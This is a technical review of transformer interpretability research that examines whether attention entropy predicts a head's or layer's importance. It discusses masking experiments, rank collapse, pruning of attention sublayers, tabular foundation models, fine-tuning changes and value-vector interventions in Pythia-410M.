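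The experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of depth. Three of the four diffuse heads are in the first layer, where damage spreads furthest, while the sharp ones are all deeper. No control set contained more than one first-layer head. One control set also included a diffuse head from layer 2, although the random sets were supposed to exclude diffuse heads. Masking that set lowered the MATH-500 score only to 24, so the first-layer heads probably account for most of the damage. A fairer control would mask the three sharpest heads in the first layer.

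The MMLU score of 18% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the masked model must often have failed to give a usable answer. That looks more like general disruption than a specific loss of reasoning. If masking set the heads' outputs to zero, replacing them with their average values instead would show how much of the damage came from losing information.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary result from HIES, a 2025 pruning method that combines entropy with a measure of each head's effect on the loss. Its developers reported stable performance after removing high-entropy heads, but they tested it only on sentiment classification, where a few words often determine the answer.

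### Comparing heads in the same layer

A second experiment avoids the problem of depth by comparing diffuse and sharp heads within one layer. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their 16-layer model in which part of one layer ran a second time. The table shows how much this lowered perplexity from the ordinary model's 23.97.

| Layer | Two most diffuse heads repeated | Two sharpest heads repeated | All heads repeated | Whole layer repeated |
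|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Repeating the diffuse heads helped most at all three depths, but in layers 2 and 8, repeating the sharp heads gave at least 90% of the same benefit. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the last layer shows a clear difference. The experiment also measures what a model gains from using a head twice, which may differ from what it would lose without the head.

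The theoretical argument for preferring diffuse heads is weak. According to Chen and colleagues, repeated attention settles faster when the trace of the attention matrix (the sum of the weights that tokens give to themselves) is small, and high entropy keeps it small. But if every token gives all its weight to the first token, entropy is zero and the trace is 1, whereas if every token spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the trace for a text of 1,000 tokens is about 7.5. By this criterion, attention fixed entirely on the first token would settle faster than perfectly diffuse attention.

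### How attention can be sharp and uninformative

An example with three tokens shows why entropy is a poor guide to what a head contributes. The tokens have value vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, and each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens. Each row of the attention matrix contains one token's weights.

| Pattern | Rows of the attention matrix | Outputs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the first token | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | v₁, v₁, v₁ | 1 |
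| All weight on the previous token | (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | v₁, v₁, v₂ | 2 |
| Even weights | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | v₁, (v₁ + v₂)/2, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3 | 3 |

The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In the first two patterns, every token has an attention entropy of zero, but the first pattern gives all three tokens the same vector, while the second gives the third token information about what came before it. The even pattern is the most diffuse, but a later calculation could still recover v₁, v₂ and v₃ from its outputs by subtraction.

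When the first token is always the same opening marker, v₁ is the same for every text, because the marker can attend only to itself. A head with the first pattern then adds a constant to the stream and provides no information about the input. If all the weight falls on a token that varies between texts, such as the subject of a question, the head is still useful because it passes that token's content to every later position.

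Rank collapse is a related problem that affects the tokens' vectors rather than the attention matrix. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, so repeated attention can make them all alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives three quarters of its weight to itself and a quarter to the other. The gap between the values halves with every layer and falls below 0.001 after ten layers.

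In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that the vectors can converge even faster than this in networks made only of attention sublayers. As the tokens become more alike, so do their scores, which evens out the attention and speeds up the mixing. Residual connections counteract the collapse because each token keeps its own vector and only adds the average to it. In an ordinary transformer, a layer whose attention has rank one may therefore be useless and still leave the tokens distinguishable.

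Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) report in *Inheritune* that many attention matrices in the deeper layers of GPT-2 models are close to rank one, often with most of their weight in a single column. They call layers with such matrices "lazy layers". Their method starts a smaller model from the early layers of a larger one, then trains it and adds layers as needed. A 16-layer version of GPT-2 Medium trained this way matched the performance of the 24-layer original. This is evidence that a model can perform as well with fewer layers, but not that removing the lazy layers from the trained 24-layer model would be harmless.

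### Removing attention but keeping the feed-forward sublayers

Many late attention sublayers can be removed with little loss in performance, which suggests that sharp attention there may not be essential. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) ranked sublayers by the similarity between their inputs and outputs, and removed the half of Llama 2 70B's attention sublayers that changed their inputs least. The model ran 48.4% faster and its performance fell by only 2.4%. The ranking doesn't use attention entropy, so it doesn't show whether the removed sublayers had sharp or diffuse attention.

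*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained language models with simplified forms of attention. Models that couldn't mix information between tokens performed close to chance. But the attention weights in some layers could be independent of the text's content, as long as other layers kept standard attention.

In image models too, it matters which attention sublayers are removed. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, worked with DeiT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer. They estimated the entropy of a layer's output by adding up the logarithm of each component's standard deviation σ:

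H ∝ Σ log σⱼ

They then scored each attention sublayer by its transfer entropy, the change in the final layer's output entropy when they bypassed that sublayer. A greedy search removed the sublayer with the smallest effect, recalculated the scores without it, and repeated the process. Over 300 passes through the training images, they faded out the chosen sublayers so the rest of the network could adapt.

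Five of the trained model's 12 attention sublayers could be removed without lowering its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Removing six lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the six were chosen at random. Removing even four at random lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.9%.

Despite its name, transfer entropy here depends on how much the network's output varies between images, not on how sharply its heads attend. A head that always attends to one patch of the image would have an attention entropy of zero, but its output could vary greatly because the patch looks different in each image. Lin and colleagues succeeded by measuring the effect of bypassing each sublayer, and their results don't show that selecting sublayers by attention entropy would have produced the same choices.

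They also report that layers near the bottom of the network have lower output entropy, and treat this as a sign that attention there carries little information. But the measurement includes the residual stream, and the formula gives a higher value for longer vectors. Part of the rise in entropy with depth may therefore come from the growth of the residual stream.

### Layers with diffuse attention at every depth

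Transformers for tabular data are a useful comparison because their attention barely sharpens. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) found in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* that the models' attention entropy averaged 81–95% of its maximum. With 1,000 rows in the context, that is equivalent to attending evenly to about 270 to 710 of them. Only one block, in a model called TabFM, fell below 70%.

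Although the profile is flat, the five rows with the most attention differed considerably from one block to the next. Of the rows in either of two blocks' top fives, only 10–19% on average were in both, though this is far more than the 0.5% expected by chance.

To find out which blocks matter, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced each one with a fitted linear map and measured the change in ROC-AUC on eight clinical datasets. In models that attend only between rows, no replacement changed the score by more than 0.007. Models that attend both between rows and between columns each had one critical block, the first in TabPFNv2 and the fourth in LimiX-16M. Replacing any other block changed the score by at most 0.043 in TabPFNv2 and 0.009 in LimiX-16M.

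One block can therefore matter much more than the rest even when attention is fairly diffuse throughout the network. Replacing a block changed the attention entropy of the remaining blocks by no more than 2%, so their sharpness didn't depend much on the missing block. The elimination account would predict a larger change if each block narrowed the options for the next. But these models classify rows of a table, and their attention hardly sharpens to begin with, so the result may not apply to language models. Qwen3-4B, measured for comparison, had much sharper and more variable attention.

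The replaced blocks made changes that the rest of the model needed, but a linear map could reproduce most of them. Across the wider set of datasets, replacing half of a model's blocks with one linear map lowered the median ROC-AUC by at most 0.002. When the researchers kept only one block, most models still worked with the map but fell to near chance without it.

A block's importance also depended on which others remained. Keeping only the critical first block of TabPFNv2 lowered ROC-AUC by 0.281, while keeping only the last block lowered it by 0.071. Cannistraci and Vogt attribute this to the final classifier, which relies on inputs in the form that the last block produces. No measurement of a single block's attention could predict this reversal, because it depends on how the blocks fit together.

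### Changes in attention during fine-tuning

Another possible sign of importance is how much a layer's attention changes when a model learns a new task. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned each of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured a layer's change as the KL divergence between each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the layer's heads.

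They estimated causal importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another component's input. The method compares the activations a on a normal input x with those on a corrupted input x′, in which a mask hides the words that matter for the task. It then multiplies the difference by the gradient of the model's score L and averages over examples:

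importance = |mean of ∇L · (a(x) − a(x′))|

This is an approximation, so Li and colleagues checked it by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked edges with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but don't give a correlation coefficient.

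The measured changes in attention are suspiciously large in Llama-3.2-1B, where the average divergence was about 7 to 10, compared with between 0 and 1 in Llama 2 7B. If a head originally gave all its weight to one token, a divergence of 7 nats would mean that fine-tuning had cut that weight to below 0.1%. A change that large in most heads would be surprising after two or three passes through the training data.

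Even a reliable measure of change wouldn't measure sharpness. A head that already attends to the right token may need no adjustment, so it could be sharp and essential but score zero for change. Another head could move its weight between two sinks, which would produce a large divergence but hardly alter its output.

### Removing the uncertainty direction from Pythia-410M

Agarwal and colleagues intervened on the value vectors of Pythia-410M. They link these vectors to the refinement that follows after attention has settled. The prompts labelled up to eight words as positive or negative, then presented a new word. The researchers could calculate from the labels how uncertain a Bayesian observer would be.

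Using 200 prompts, they found the direction u along which a layer's value vectors varied most, and oriented it so that higher values went with more uncertain predictions. They then removed that direction from every value vector v:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

They made this change in layers 12 and 23 separately, and then in five layers at once. Removing u from all five layers reduced the correlation between the vectors' position along u and the uncertainty of the model's predictions from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's average error and its agreement with the Bayesian calculation changed by less than 1%. As a control, they removed random directions from the same layers, which improved both measures and left the original geometry intact.

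Removing the component along u disrupts the geometry almost automatically, because the position of v′ along u is then zero for every prompt and can't track anything. A random direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions is almost perpendicular to u, so removing it hardly affects that position. The finding about behaviour is more informative, although position along u accounted for only about 7% of the variation in uncertainty to begin with (a correlation of 0.27).

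The intervention also left the attention weights in the first edited layer unchanged, and u tracks the entropy of the next-token prediction, not the entropy of attention. The intervention therefore doesn't test whether the model needs sharp attention.

### When sharp attention does matter

A direct test is to flatten the attention and leave everything else in place, which Zhu and colleagues did in the upper half of their trained models. This damaged the ordinary model far more than the one with slower early learning, so the same architecture can depend on selective attention to very different degrees.

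Sharpness is also a better guide when a task requires one particular token and the head is known to find it. For example, removing induction heads makes a model worse at copying repeated sequences, but those heads don't necessarily matter for other tasks. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's induction heads with the heads attached to its 400 most important edges. They report the overlap as a percentage of all heads in either group, so readers can calculate how many heads the groups shared.

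| Task | Induction heads | Important heads, out of 144 | In both groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 24 | 80 | 2 | 13 |
| English–French translation (KDE4) | 24 | 99 | 9 | 17 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 24 | 98 | 14 | 16 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 24 | 109 | 19 | 18 |

On the two question-answering tasks, where the answer is in the text, induction heads were about as likely to be important as any other head, but on film reviews they were far less likely to be. The researchers identified these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, and a review contains few repeated sequences for them to match. The heads may instead attend to the opening marker, where their attention looks just as sharp.
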